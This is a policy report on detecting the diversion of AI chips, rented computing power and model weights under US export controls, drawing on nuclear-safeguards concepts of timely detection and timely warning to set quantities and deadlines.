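# Detecting the diversion of AI chips and model weights in time to act

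## What diversion of chips and weights means

In export control, diversion is the movement of a controlled item to a user or use that a law, license or agreement forbids. In artificial intelligence (AI), the items are the specialized chips that companies use to train and run large models, the computing power of those chips, which customers can rent remotely, and the trained models themselves, which are stored as files.

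The United States has restricted exports of advanced AI chips to China since October 2022. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce Department office that administers export controls, has rewritten the rules several times. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), a law firm's client alert, gives the purpose as limiting the computing power that companies headquartered in China can obtain for frontier models, the most capable models of their day. Such a restriction depends on somebody noticing early when a buyer gets around it. If investigators find a smuggled shipment two years after it arrived, they may still win a conviction, but the buyer has already used the chips for two years.

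### Chips, servers, data centers and weights

An AI chip is a processor built for training and running large AI models. It does many simple multiplications and additions in parallel, and fast memory in the same package supplies the numbers. The best-known examples are the H100 and H200 from the American company Nvidia. The H200 is a version of the H100 with more memory. US rules use a measure called total processing performance (TPP), which is the number of trillions of operations a chip can do per second multiplied by the length in bits of the numbers it works on. An H100 can do about 990 trillion operations per second on 16-bit numbers, so its TPP is about 15,800.

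A server is the computer that holds the chips, commonly eight of them, along with ordinary processors, network cards and power supplies. A data center is the building that houses the servers and provides electricity, cooling and network links. Each layer has its own seller and paperwork. The chip maker sells to a server maker, the server maker ships to a distributor or a data center operator, and the operator may rent the machines to someone else. The chip maker may have direct knowledge of only the first sale.

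Model weights are the numbers that training adjusts until the model performs well. The law firm Steptoe compared them to an instruction manual in May 2025. Anyone with the weights and enough chips can run the model without repeating the training. A model with a trillion weights, each stored in two bytes, takes up two terabytes. That fits on a portable drive and takes about four and a half hours to send over a connection of one gigabit per second.

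Chips are objects, so an inspector can draw up a balance for them:

*chips unaccounted for = chips delivered − chips found on site − chips recorded as scrapped or lawfully moved*

If the records list more chips than a physical count finds, either the records are wrong or somebody has taken chips. This check doesn't work for weights, because the owner still has the original after someone copies it. Evidence of copying has to come from other sources: a log of who opened the files, an unusual volume of outgoing traffic, or a rival's model that behaves suspiciously like the owner's.

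### Four forms of diversion

In the simplest case, chips physically move to a user who is not allowed to have them. Steptoe listed some of the routes, which include using subsidiaries to get around license limits, buying through third countries or the informal economy, and rerouting orders bound for data centers elsewhere. Border checks would miss chips that change hands after a lawful import, with shell companies hiding the real user, a route that Tang and Tran (2026) describe in *A Changing Export Control Landscape*, a memo for the Institute for Security and Technology, a US think tank.

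A barred user can also rent chips. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) describes remote access as using the computing power of chips in another company's data center, typically by renting capacity there. The chips stay where the exporter sent them. The National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) reports that Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand rose among the top importers of advanced AI chips as the United States tightened its controls on China, because Chinese companies that could not lawfully buy the chips could apparently rent them there. Whether a rental counts as diversion depends on its date and size. BIS had earlier advised that a computing service fell outside its rules, and it did not expressly require a license for chips going to data centers that rent large amounts of computing power to Chinese companies that cannot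 lawfully buy them until it issued a rule in November 2026.

Chips that a company holds lawfully can serve a forbidden purpose. An internet company with a valid license might use part of its cluster for military work. Nothing crosses a border, and there may be no new customer. According to Mondaq's *BIS Rescinds Its AI Diffusion Rule And Issues Compliance Guidance*, a May 2025 BIS policy statement treats supplying chips to a data center that trains models for companies headquartered in China as a red flag for possible use in weapons of mass destruction or military intelligence. This is a weak warning sign because it also covers much ordinary commercial work. Tang and Tran consider end use inside China "structurally very difficult" to verify, partly because Chinese policy deliberately blurs the line between civilian and military industry.

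The fourth form is exfiltration, the unauthorized copying of weights out of their owner's systems. The thief can be an employee with access or an outsider who breaks in, and either may have state backing. Running a large model for many users still takes chips, so stealing weights can create new demand for smuggled or rented chips.

| Form | Who might do it | Who is placed to notice | Does a count of chips change? |
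|---|---|---|---|
| Chips moved to a barred user | Smuggler, shell company, lawful buyer that resells; a state or company as final customer | Chip maker, server maker, customs, the data center named on the order | Yes |
| Chips rented to a barred user | Company that may not buy the chips, often through an intermediary | Data center or cloud operator | No |
| Lawful chips used for a forbidden purpose | State agency, or a company working for one | Data center operator, intelligence service | No |
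| Weights copied | Insider, outside intruder, a state behind either | AI laboratory, its cloud provider, intelligence service | No |

Only the first form of diversion leaves a gap in an inventory. Better counting, the focus of much of the public debate on chip smuggling, therefore does not directly address the other three.

The observers also differ in what they can see. Customs officers see declared goods once, at a border. Cloud operators already meter usage for billing and, as Tang and Tran note, can in principle cut a customer off in real time, but they lose much of this advantage when the customer uses an intermediary that raises no suspicion. An intelligence service may see parts of all four forms, and Tang and Tran ask whether intelligence agencies are now best placed to make enforcement credible.

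### What US law restricts in December 2026

Exporters need a license to send advanced AI chips to Macau or to countries under a US arms embargo, including China, Russia, Iran and North Korea. They also need one to send the chips to a company in any country if its headquarters or ultimate parent is in one of those places. The requirement also covers two wider groups of countries that BIS lists on national security and missile technology grounds. Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) reports that the requirement has also applied to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil since November 19, 2026, with an exception for certain US-related parties, and that the United Arab Emirates has separate rules with preapproved entities.

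For most such exports to China BIS starts from a presumption of denial. The H200 is the important exception. Under the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026), in force since January 15, officials judge applications for the H200 and comparable or weaker chips case by case, on these terms:

- The chip has a TPP below 21,000 and a memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes per second.
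- It ships from the United States, after an independent US laboratory has tested a sample of the batch. Chips from Taiwan therefore make a detour through America, where a 25 percent tariff falls due.
- Exports of the product to China and Macau amount to no more than half the computing power that US customers have received in the same product.
- No military, military-intelligence, nuclear, missile, chemical or biological weapons user or use is involved, including by remote access.
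- The buyer screens its own customers and describes its physical security, and the exporter gives BIS a list of intended remote users in China and seven other places.
- A buyer that rents out the chips does not pass on weights trained on them to anyone whom the license application did not disclose, unless BIS agrees.

Most of these terms depend on certifications and documents that the exporter submits before shipping the chips. The laboratory tests how fast a chip is, which doesn't show where the chip will be a year later. BIS may confirm the certifications by any method it thinks appropriate, but the rule sets no schedule for inspections in China, and Tang and Tran expect the terms to be hard to audit once the chips are there.

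Trade under the rule has been slow and, even where legal, hard to follow. Quaggin (2026), *US says Nvidia’s H200 exports to China remain ‘trivial’ despite approvals*, reports that Jeffrey Kessler, a senior US commerce official, told Congress in July 2026 that only a "very small quantity" had reached mainland China and Hong Kong. In August China approved the first deliveries to the internet companies ByteDance and Tencent under case-by-case import licenses, according to James (2026), *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses*. The US allowance was understood to be up to 100,000 chips per company, most of which had to stay outside the mainland. On November 17 Nvidia said that it had stopped shipping H200s to China. The Straits Times' *Nvidia stops selling AI chips to China despite US approval* puts its licensed sales to China in the preceding quarter at $2.4 billion.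 Republic World's *Nvidia Stops Shipping US-Approved H200 AI Chips To China*, citing Reuters, reports that about 600,000 H200s were in Hong Kong because Beijing had withheld approval for large-scale imports, and that several large internet companies had obtained about 10,000 each.

These figures are hard to reconcile. Revenue of $2.4 billion from 600,000 chips would be $4,000 per chip, a small fraction of an H200's price. At an assumed price of $30,000, that revenue would correspond to about 80,000 chips, which is compatible with several companies receiving 10,000 each. Nvidia may book the stored chips under another country or may not have counted them as sold yet, or the report of the stockpile may be wrong. In any of these cases, the public record of lawful trade is uncertain by hundreds of thousands of chips, so an analyst who relies on it could miss a diversion of tens of thousands.

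US export law now covers model weights less than it did. The *AI Diffusion Rule*, which the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) issued in January 2025, created a specific export control on weights under Export Control Classification Number (ECCN) 4E091, an entry on the US control list. The control applied to closed models (those with unpublished weights) trained with more than 10^26 operations. The rule also covered rented computing power. Mondaq's *Throwing Away The Toaster* explains that the rule presumed certain rentals to Chinese developers would lead to an unauthorized export of the resulting weights. BIS announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce the rule, and it removed 4E091 on November 19, 2026, as Holland & Knight and Morrison Foerster report.

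Since BIS had never enforced the control, its repeal changed little in practice. It does remove a possible source of evidence, because a laboratory no longer needs a license under 4E091 to send closed weights to a foreign partner, so officials have no application to compare with later events. Stealing weights remains a crime under US laws on trade secrets and computer intrusion. For transfers that the owner agrees to, what counts as diversion now depends largely on contracts, sanctions, general end-use rules, and the H200 term about weights trained on licensed chips.

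### From first sign to response

The word "detected" can refer to any of four moments, which can be months apart. The *first sign* is the earliest observation that someone could have recognized as evidence of diversion. *Suspicion* begins when someone thinks diversion is likely enough to investigate. *Confirmation* comes when the evidence is strong enough for the response the authorities intend, and the *response* is when their action takes effect.

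An invented case shows why the distinction matters. A distributor receives 64 servers containing 512 chips and sends them to a barred buyer on March 10. On April 2, the server maker gets a repair request from a city where the distributor has no customers, and files it away. On June 15, the server maker's compliance officer compares the request with the shipping records and becomes suspicious. An inspector visits the distributor on September 20 and finds the server hall empty. On November 5, BIS cuts the distributor off from further purchases.

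The whole process took 240 days, and a sign existed after 23 days. Tracking devices on the servers could have saved at most 23 days, while a clerk who read repair requests promptly could have saved 74. Suppose also that the buyer needed 180 days to turn the chips into the capability that the controls are meant to prevent (the conversion time). Suspicion arose on day 97, well within that period, but was not confirmed until day 194, after the period had ended.

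The detection delay, the time between the start of a diversion and its discovery by someone able to act, is then either 97 or 194 days, depending on how much evidence that person needs before acting. A server maker can hold back the next delivery on suspicion alone, but a prosecutor needs more than that to bring charges. The response in this case stopped future purchases but recovered no chips, so the type of response matters as well as its timing.

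A first sign can also precede the diversion, for instance when a company founded last month orders a thousand servers.

### Four kinds of indicator

An indicator is an observation that is more likely if diversion is happening than if it is not. Its strength is the ratio of those two likelihoods. An observation that appears in nine out of ten cases of diversion is weak evidence if it also appears in eight out of ten honest businesses.

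Technical indicators come from the hardware, the software or the site. One example is a signal that a chip is in a country for which it has no license. Nvidia has developed software that can show which country certain chips are running in. Tang and Tran describe early prototypes of such location checks as accurate to a few hundred miles, which is enough to set priorities for inspectors but too coarse near a border. As of February 2026, Nvidia's software appeared to work only on its Blackwell chips, which do not include the H200.

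Economic indicators of diversion come from prices, trade flows and company records. For example, Malaysia's chip imports in the mid-2020s were far out of proportion to its economy. This is only modest evidence of smuggling, because data centers that rented to Chinese companies, believing this was legal, would have produced the same surge in imports.

A political indicator is a sign of what a government intends or will overlook. One example is a refusal to let US officials carry out end-use checks, which are inspections to establish whether exported goods are where the buyer declared. According to The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026), the Commerce Department says it will watch for countries that tolerate evasion. Such signs can appear early, but they seldom identify a particular shipment.

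Informational indicators are things that people say, write or leak. For example, a warehouse worker might report that colleagues are peeling serial numbers off servers. A single report like this may reveal what months of trade statistics could not, if it is true and reaches someone who understands what it means.

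## Timely detection and timely warning in nuclear safeguards

Governments have argued since the 1970s about how soon a diversion of nuclear material must be discovered, and nuclear policy has two standards. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects civilian nuclear sites around the world, aims for timely detection, which means discovering a diversion before the diverter could turn the material into bomb parts. US law on nuclear exports calls for timely warning, which must reach Washington well before a weapon exists and, unlike timely detection, sets aside time for a response.

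Plutonium is a good example for comparing timely detection with timely warning. It forms in the uranium fuel of a reactor, where it is mixed with intensely radioactive waste. A reprocessing plant dissolves the used fuel and separates out the plutonium, which a country can use as reactor fuel or in a bomb.

### Quantities, conversion times and inspection goals

IAEA inspections under the Non-Proliferation Treaty are meant to detect the diversion of "significant quantities" of nuclear material in good time. The document that set this objective did not define its key terms. Cochran (2005), in *Adequacy of IAEA’s Safeguards for Achieving Timely Detection*, recounts that a group of technical advisers worked on the problem for several years and in 1977 proposed values for the significant quantity, the detection time, the probability of detection and the probability of a false alarm. The advisers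 offered these values as provisional guidelines for planning inspections, and the agency accepted them as such.

The IAEA's current *Safeguards Glossary*, published in 2022, defines a significant quantity as the approximate amount of nuclear material at which inspectors can no longer rule out that someone could make a nuclear explosive. For plutonium it is 8 kilograms, which is more than the finished device would contain because the figure allows for unavoidable losses in processing.

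Cochran thinks the values are much too high. He and his colleagues at the Natural Resources Defense Council, a US environmental organization, proposed cutting those for plutonium and highly enriched uranium to about an eighth of their current level. By their estimate, a 20-kiloton explosion, roughly the size of the Nagasaki bomb, takes 3 kilograms of plutonium for a country with advanced skills and 6 for one with modest skills. If they are right, a country could divert just under the 8-kilogram threshold and have enough plutonium for one weapon, or for two if its skills are advanced.

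For nuclear material, the conversion time runs until the country has finished metal components. The IAEA conservatively assumes that all the necessary plants exist, that the country has rehearsed the process with substitute materials, and that it has already built and tested the non-nuclear parts of the bomb. The estimate leaves out final assembly and transport to the conversion plant, so a usable weapon would take somewhat longer. Cochran checked the shortest conversion time against the Hiroshima bomb and estimated that Los Alamos made the bomb's last uranium components in nine days or less in July 1945.

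| Material | Significant quantity | Conversion time | Timeliness goal (2001 glossary) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plutonium metal | 8 kg | 7–10 days | 1 month |
| Plutonium oxide and other unirradiated compounds | 8 kg | 1–3 weeks | 1 month |
| Plutonium in used reactor fuel | 8 kg | 1–3 months | 3 months |
| Highly enriched uranium metal | 25 kg of uranium-235 | 7–10 days | 1 month |
| Low enriched uranium | 75 kg of uranium-235 | 3–12 months | 1 year |

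The last column shows how quickly the agency aimed to detect an abrupt diversion, in which a country removes a significant quantity in a single action. Cochran quotes these goals from the 2001 edition of the glossary. They applied unless the IAEA had concluded that a country had no hidden nuclear activities, in which case longer periods were possible. The 2022 edition still ties the frequency of inspections to timeliness goals, but the agency now also draws up plans for individual countries, each with its own inspection frequency. The 2001 figures are therefore best read as a benchmark. According to Cochran, inspections were less frequent than the goals required because of limited resources and resistance from member countries.

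The detection goal for separated plutonium is longer than the conversion time it is supposed to match. A country that removes plutonium oxide the day after a monthly inspection could have metal components one to three weeks later, before the inspectors return. Cochran calls the mismatch puzzling and adds that a month is also too short for diplomatic pressure to stop a weapon program.

### The chance that inspectors find a loss

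A visit within the conversion time helps only if the inspectors notice that something is missing. They seldom measure everything. For a store of separate containers, the IAEA calculates how many to check with this formula:

*n = N × (1 − β^(1/D))*

Here *n* is the number of containers to check, *N* is the number in the store, and *β* is the acceptable probability of missing the diversion. *D* is the smallest number of containers a diverter would have to empty to collect a significant quantity.

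A hypothetical store holds 400 cans, each containing 2 kilograms of plutonium as oxide. A diverter must empty at least four cans to get 8 kilograms. The IAEA commonly uses three verification levels, which correspond to a 20, 50 or 90 percent chance of picking at least one emptied can. In this store, inspectors would have to check 22, 64 or 176 cans. They must also recognize a can with missing plutonium when they measure it. This is easy if the can is empty, but hard if the diverter has taken a few grams from every can, because only a very precise measurement would show the difference.

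Timing further reduces the chance of detecting a diversion before conversion is complete. Suppose that inspectors visit the store every 30 days, that each visit has a 50 percent chance of detecting a diversion, and that conversion takes 21 days. If the diverter acts on a random day, the next visit falls within the conversion time in 70 percent of cases, so the chance of timely detection is 35 percent. If conversion takes 7 days, the chance drops to about 12 percent. A diverter who knows the schedule can reduce it to zero by acting the day after a visit. To counter this, the IAEA makes some inspections on random dates and at short notice.

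Reprocessing plants are harder to check because much of the plutonium is in solution and inspectors cannot count it. They instead draw up a balance like the one for chips and examine the material unaccounted for, which is the difference between the recorded and measured stock. This difference should be zero in a store of sealed cans, but it almost never is in a reprocessing plant because every measurement has an error. The IAEA expects the plutonium balance at such a plant to have a standard deviation of about 1 percent.

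Cochran's example is a pilot plant that processes 80 tonnes of used fuel a year. About 1 percent of the fuel, or 800 kilograms, is plutonium. The normal measurement error is 1 percent of that, or 8 kilograms, which equals one significant quantity. The IAEA generally sets a low probability of a false alarm, such as 1 percent. At that level, if errors follow the usual bell curve and the plant draws up one balance a year, inspectors should raise an alarm only when more than about 19 kilograms appear to be missing. A real loss of 8 kilograms would trigger that alarm about 9 percent of the time. For a 90 percent chance of detection, the loss would have to reach about 29 kilograms, or more than three significant quantities.

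Accepting a 5 percent false-alarm rate raises the chance of detecting the 8-kilogram loss only to about 26 percent, and a plant with no diversion would come under suspicion about once in every twenty balances. Cameras, seals and more frequent balances are more promising, but Cochran doubts that they are enough at commercial plants ten times the size of the pilot plant. He thinks a country could divert a significant quantity from such a plant in about a month without detection.

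### What the US standard adds

Under its nuclear cooperation agreements, the United States generally has a say over the reprocessing of fuel that it supplied or that was used in American-built reactors. Before 1978, US officials granted requests to reprocess such fuel "almost as a matter of course", according to a legal commentary quoted in *U.S. Law, Advance Consents for Reprocessing and the “Timely Warning” Standard* (Greenberg, 2019). Greenberg is a critic of later administrations' policy, and his account reflects that.

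Congress tightened the procedure in the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Act of March 1978, which added section 131 to the Atomic Energy Act of 1954. Before approving reprocessing, the Secretary of Energy must find, in consultation with the Secretary of State, that it will not significantly increase the risk of proliferation. The Secretary of Energy must give "foremost consideration" to whether the conditions will ensure "timely warning to the United States of any diversion well in advance" of when a country without nuclear weapons could turn the material into an explosive. Senator John Glenn, a principal sponsor, told the Senate that no part of the bill mattered more for preventing proliferation.

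The two standards set different deadlines:

*timely detection: detection delay ≤ conversion time*

*timely warning: detection delay + time to respond ≤ time to a finished weapon*

A finished weapon takes slightly longer to make than its metal components, so the US deadline falls a little later. But officials must complete the whole response before that deadline, and responding to nuclear diversion is slow. The IAEA's staff has to report to its Board of Governors, which then has to take the matter to the UN Security Council. Cochran doubts that a month is enough even for those steps.

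Suppose an effective response takes 60 days and a country could build a weapon from plutonium metal in 14. Even if the diversion were detected instantly, the response would come 46 days too late. If the plutonium were in used fuel and the country needed 90 days, detection within 30 days would be soon enough. Reprocessing removes most of those 90 days, which helps explain why Congress attached the timely warning standard to decisions about reprocessing. The response was also too late in the invented case of the 512 smuggled chips, where suspicion arose within the conversion time but the response came after it.

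Section 131 is also stricter because it refers to "any diversion", with no minimum quantity, and to conditions that will "ensure" warning, whereas the IAEA plans for stated probabilities of detection. Gary Milhollin, a professor who testified to Congress in 1985, described the goal as holding and processing plutonium so that the United States would learn of a diversion well before anyone could make a weapon from it. Greenberg notes that the IAEA does not regard timely warning as its job.

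### The dispute over political and trade signs

If a country can make plutonium metal into a weapon within two weeks, a useful warning has to come before the diversion, from signs that the country is preparing for it. Policymakers in Washington disagreed in the 1980s about whether such signs could satisfy section 131 of the Atomic Energy Act.

Leonard Weiss, who worked on nonproliferation for Senator Glenn, analyzed the law and concluded that the standard was "essentially" technical. He read it as mainly requiring a comparison of how long conversion takes with how long safeguards need to reveal a loss. The General Accounting Office (GAO), which audits the government for Congress, was more cautious. In February 1988 it called the technical assessment of conversion time "crucial" to the decision, which left room for other evidence.

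The Reagan administration had cast the net much wider in its 1987 analysis of a new agreement with Japan. Greenberg lists the factors it considered:

- the relevant capabilities of Japan's research, development and production programs
- its industrial, scientific and technical capabilities
- the nuclear material available in the country
- indicators of activities related to diversion, including safeguards, signs of work on nuclear explosives, and political and trade indicators

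Greenberg dismisses this as "the whole ball of wax". The criticism is too broad, because several of the factors also belong in a technical analysis. Industrial and scientific capabilities help determine the conversion time, and in Japan's case they counted against approval, since a country with excellent factories and engineers can convert plutonium quickly. Safeguards determine much of the detection delay. The real disagreement was over the political and trade indicators.

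Milhollin and Greenberg object that counting political factors makes the timely warning standard redundant. Section 131 already requires a finding on the overall risk of proliferation, which takes political, social and economic conditions into account. If timely warning depended on the same conditions, Congress would have had no reason to single it out for "foremost consideration", and courts avoid readings that leave part of a statute without effect.

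The argument establishes that timely warning must be a separate question from overall risk, but the same fact can be relevant to both. A free press and resident American engineers make a secret weapons program harder to hide, so they affect how soon the United States would know if a country diverted plutonium. Whether the country is a close ally is mainly relevant to how likely it is to divert plutonium at all.

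Officials who do not separate the chance of diversion from the chance of timely warning can badly underestimate the risk by counting the same evidence twice. Suppose they put the chance of diversion over some period at 10 percent and the chance of timely warning, if diversion occurs, at 50 percent. The chance of a diversion without timely warning is then 5 percent. If they lower the chance of diversion to 1 percent because the country is an ally, the result falls to 0.5 percent. If they also cite the alliance to raise the chance of warning to 95 percent, the result falls to 0.05 percent, and they have used one piece of evidence to make two tenfold reductions.

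The best argument for counting nontechnical signs rests on the IAEA's assumptions. A country can convert plutonium metal in 7 to 10 days only if it has already built the conversion plant, rehearsed the process and made the other parts of the bomb. Those preparations may take years and require equipment, money and specialists, and an intelligence service might notice some of this before any plutonium goes missing. Trade indicators and signs of work on explosives can therefore provide warning that plutonium accounting cannot. GAO's 1988 report gives this view some support, since it mentioned US political relations with the partner among the conditions that would have to hold over the life of the agreement.

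A literal reader of section 131 could reply that the law requires warning of a diversion, and that a suspicious purchase of equipment is not a diversion. Political evidence also goes out of date quickly. The House report on the 1978 act warned that a sudden political shock might push a country with weapons material at hand into building a bomb. An earlier, reassuring judgment about its government would then be wrong when it was most needed.

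The technical reading does not rule out every approval either. Timely warning is the foremost consideration, which implies that there are others, so officials could still approve a request based on a partner's record and political stability. They would have to acknowledge that warning was poor and explain why the overall risk was still acceptable. The House committee similarly expected that, in the short term, officials would approve requests only for a compelling need, such as a severe shortage of storage for used fuel.

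GAO's reading is the easiest of these to defend. Technical analysis sets the deadline, regardless of what officials believe about a government's intentions. Political and trade evidence should count toward timely warning when it makes earlier discovery more likely, but evidence that only makes diversion less likely belongs in the finding on overall risk.

The IAEA similarly makes no judgment about a country's intentions when it analyzes the paths by which that country could obtain weapons material, but it does use open sources and information from third parties alongside its inspections. An agency can thus use evidence beyond technical measurements without rating governments by their trustworthiness.

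### The Japan agreement and 30-year consents

The Reagan administration also wanted to grant approvals decades in advance. Officials under President Carter had reviewed requests case by case. GAO's *The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Act Of 1978 Should Be Selectively Modified* (1981) advised keeping that practice, with its strict standards, until the executive branch had a long-term policy. It also reported that most major nations had criticized the US approach and that trading partners wanted more certainty about supplies. President Reagan announced in July 1981 that the United States would not hold back reprocessing in countries with advanced nuclear power programs where it posed no proliferation risk. A year later the State Department began offering long-term approvals.

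The first approvals, granted to Sweden and Norway in 1984, were for 30 years. Their fuel could go only to two named plants in Britain and France, both countries that already had nuclear weapons, and the approvals did not cover the return of separated plutonium. Opponents sued, but a federal court dismissed the case in 1985 as a political question, without ruling on whether the approvals were lawful.

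The agreement with Japan, which the administration sent to Congress in November 1987, went much further. It allowed reprocessing in Japan itself, including at plants that did not yet exist, for the life of the agreement. The United States could suspend its consent only in "the most extreme circumstances", by a decision at the highest levels of government, and then only to the minimum extent and for the minimum time necessary. Suspension is one of the responses that a timely warning is supposed to make possible, so the warning has to come earlier when suspension is harder.

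Weiss and GAO both concluded that the advance consents for Japan did not meet the timely warning standard, although GAO did not rule out every long-term consent. GAO objected to the length of the consents because nobody could say with confidence that Japan's technical capabilities, conversion times, safeguards and relations with the United States would all remain favorable for 30 years. This objection applies to both the political and the technical readings of the standard, and a broader list of indicators strengthens it because officials then have more conditions to predict. Section 131 compares the risk with the risk that exists "at the time that approval is requested", and Greenberg takes this wording as a sign that Congress expected repeated reviews.

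The Nuclear Regulatory Commission and the Defense Department opposed the agreement too. The Senate debated it on March 21, 1988, and rejected a resolution to disapprove it by 53 votes to 30. An agreement with Euratom, the European nuclear community, in 1995–96 permitted reprocessing for 30 years at any plant Euratom designated.

These agreements left section 131 with little practical force in Japan and the Euratom countries, though its text did not change. In 2019 Greenberg thought a court challenge would fail, partly because judges deferred to agencies on unclear statutes and partly because Congress had accepted the practice for decades. The Supreme Court abandoned that form of deference in 2024, which weakens his first reason. He points out that any administration can still return to case-by-case review.

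## Setting the quantity and the deadline for chips and weights

Plutonium inspectors can start from the amount needed to make one bomb. There is no equivalent number of chips, because a small cluster can do the same work as a large one if it runs for longer. How many diverted chips matter depends on how much computing the feared use requires and how long the authorities need to detect a diversion and respond. Analysts measure the size of a training run in FLOP, the number of arithmetic operations it takes, and the power of a cluster in H100-equivalents, where one unit is the computing power of a single Nvidia H100.

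### Limits in proposals and law

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) sets the lowest limit on hardware. Under its draft treaty, the United States and China would lead a halt to the development of AI far more capable than people, and every cluster above 16 H100-equivalents would have to be kept at a declared and monitored site. The limit is meant to prevent anyone from having enough unmonitored chips to train a large model in a reasonable time. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, so few hobbyists would cross the limit by accident. A lower limit would be harder to enforce because small clusters are harder to find. Scher and colleagues call their numbers best guesses and accept that the limit may have to drop to eight.

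The November 2026 US rule on rented computing power sets a limit of 12 million TPP, summed over the chips that a data center makes available to companies based in China and other restricted countries. At 15,824 TPP per H100, the limit is 758 chips, which The Vanguard USA, citing TechCrunch, rounds to 750. Jones Day's *United States Imposes License Requirements On Remote Access To Significant Computing Power* (2026) describes the target as a "significant volume of computing power", so small rentals don't need a license. According to National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026), the count includes access through an intermediary and covers data centers that share resources or workloads, so a customer can't stay under the limit just by splitting an order between two linked sites.

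A third figure, 10,000 H100-equivalents, is based on what observers can detect. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) estimates that satellite images reliably reveal data centers above this size, or about 10 megawatts, if nobody is hiding them. The estimate rests on a single analysis of public images, and intelligence agencies may do better. It doesn't measure how much harm 9,000 hidden chips could do.

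Other limits apply to the training run itself. Koopmanschap and Barten compared eight proposals, four of which give numbers, and the total above which training would be illegal ranges from 10^24 to 10^27 FLOP. Scher and colleagues chose 10^24, about a third of what the Chinese model DeepSeek-V3 took, to leave a margin for better training methods. Al Ramiah and colleagues chose 10^25, which was roughly the size of the largest training runs in 2024 according to *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (Wasil, Reed and colleagues, 2024). Miotti and colleagues, and separately Aguirre, would ban training only above 10^27 but require a license from 10^25. All these limits are meant to catch someone training a new, more capable model, and would not by themselves catch someone running an existing one.

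Miotti and Aguirre also limit the speed of a cluster, which makes their proposals comparable with the hardware limits:

| Hardware limit | H100-equivalents | What it is meant to catch |
|---|---|---|
| Scher and colleagues, monitoring | 16 | Unwatched clusters that could train a large model |
| Miotti and colleagues, license | about 100 | Clusters that need official permission |
| US rule, 12 million TPP | about 750 | Large rentals to companies from restricted countries |
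| Aguirre, license | about 1,000 | Clusters that need official permission |
| Koopmanschap and Barten, satellite detection | about 10,000 | Undeclared sites visible from space |
| Miotti and colleagues, ban | about 10,000 | Clusters that nobody may operate |
| Aguirre, ban | about 100,000 | Clusters that nobody may operate |

The highest limit is about 6,000 times the lowest. Much of that gap exists because the limits were set for different purposes, so an official who borrows one should first check what it was for.

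### From chips to training time

The time a cluster needs for a training run follows from a simple division:

*training time = training FLOP ÷ (number of chips × peak speed × utilization)*

An H100 working on 16-bit numbers has a peak speed of about 10^15 operations per second. Utilization is the share of that speed the chips reach in practice, since they spend part of their time waiting for data. At 40 percent utilization, 10,000 chips complete 4 × 10^18 operations per second, so a run of 10^25 FLOP takes 2.5 million seconds, or about 29 days.

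| H100-equivalents | 10^24 FLOP | 10^25 FLOP | 10^26 FLOP | 10^27 FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 5 years | 50 years | 495 years | 4,950 years |
| 750 | 39 days | 386 days | 10.6 years | 106 years |
| 10,000 | 2.9 days | 29 days | 290 days | 7.9 years |
| 100,000 | 7 hours | 2.9 days | 29 days | 290 days |

Scher and colleagues assume 50 percent utilization and 8-bit numbers, which an H100 processes twice as fast as 16-bit ones. Under those assumptions, 16 chips reach 10^24 FLOP in two years instead of five, and 10,000 chips reach 10^25 in 12 days instead of 29. An official setting a deadline should use the shorter times, for the same reason that the IAEA assumes a well-prepared diverter.

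The table also gives the time a cluster at the hardware limit would take to reach the banned total. At Aguirre's limit of 100,000 H100-equivalents, a cluster would need 290 days to reach his banned total of 10^27 FLOP. Miotti and colleagues set the same total but a hardware limit one-tenth as high, so inspectors would have almost eight years to notice the run.

### Adding delivery and setup

For smuggled chips, the conversion time starts when the chips leave lawful hands:

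*conversion time = shipping + installation + training time*

Suppose, for illustration, that shipping through a third country takes 30 days and installation another 60, though real cases will vary widely. The conversion time for a training run of 10^25 FLOP is then 476 days with 750 chips, 119 days with 10,000, and 93 days with 100,000. Training takes only three of those 93 days, so the deadline for a large cluster depends mostly on how fast the buyer can install the chips.

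A buyer who has already prepared a hall with power and cooling saves much of the 60 days. A customer who rents installed chips saves all 90 days, which leaves 29 days for 10,000 chips. Scher and colleagues discuss the same problem for a country that openly abandons their treaty. Such a country might be able to move quickly if the world keeps its chips, but rebuilding might take a decade or more if the world had dismantled both the chips and the factories.

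Chips can also arrive in small batches. Suppose a smuggler delivers 1,000 installed chips at the start of every month and the buyer adds each batch to the same training run. The run passes 10^25 FLOP on day 117, when the buyer has only 4,000 chips. A detection system that reacts only to the loss of 10,000 chips at once would not raise an alarm. A significant quantity for chips therefore needs to specify a period, such as 1,000 chips in any twelve months.

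### Why the deadline gets shorter

Researchers keep finding ways to train equally good models with fewer operations. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the number of operations needed falls by a factor of three each year. If that continues, 10,000 chips that need 29 days to train a model with a given capability today will need about 10 days a year from now and about 3 days the year after. To keep the training time at 29 days, officials would have to watch for 3,300 chips after one year and 1,100 after two. Progress can also come in jumps. By the same estimate, the transformer design behind today's language models cut the operations needed sevenfold.

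A diverter can finish sooner by waiting for better training methods than by starting at once. According to the table, 750 chips need 10.6 years for 10^26 FLOP. If the compute needed for a given capability falls to a third each year and the diverter learns of the improvements, the diverter can wait 2.2 years, train for 11 months and have an equally capable model after about 3.1 years. The longest times in the table can therefore overstate how long a diverter needs.

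Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that thresholds have to fall over time, because better chips fit a given amount of computing into a smaller building and new training methods can spread a run over machines with slow connections between them.

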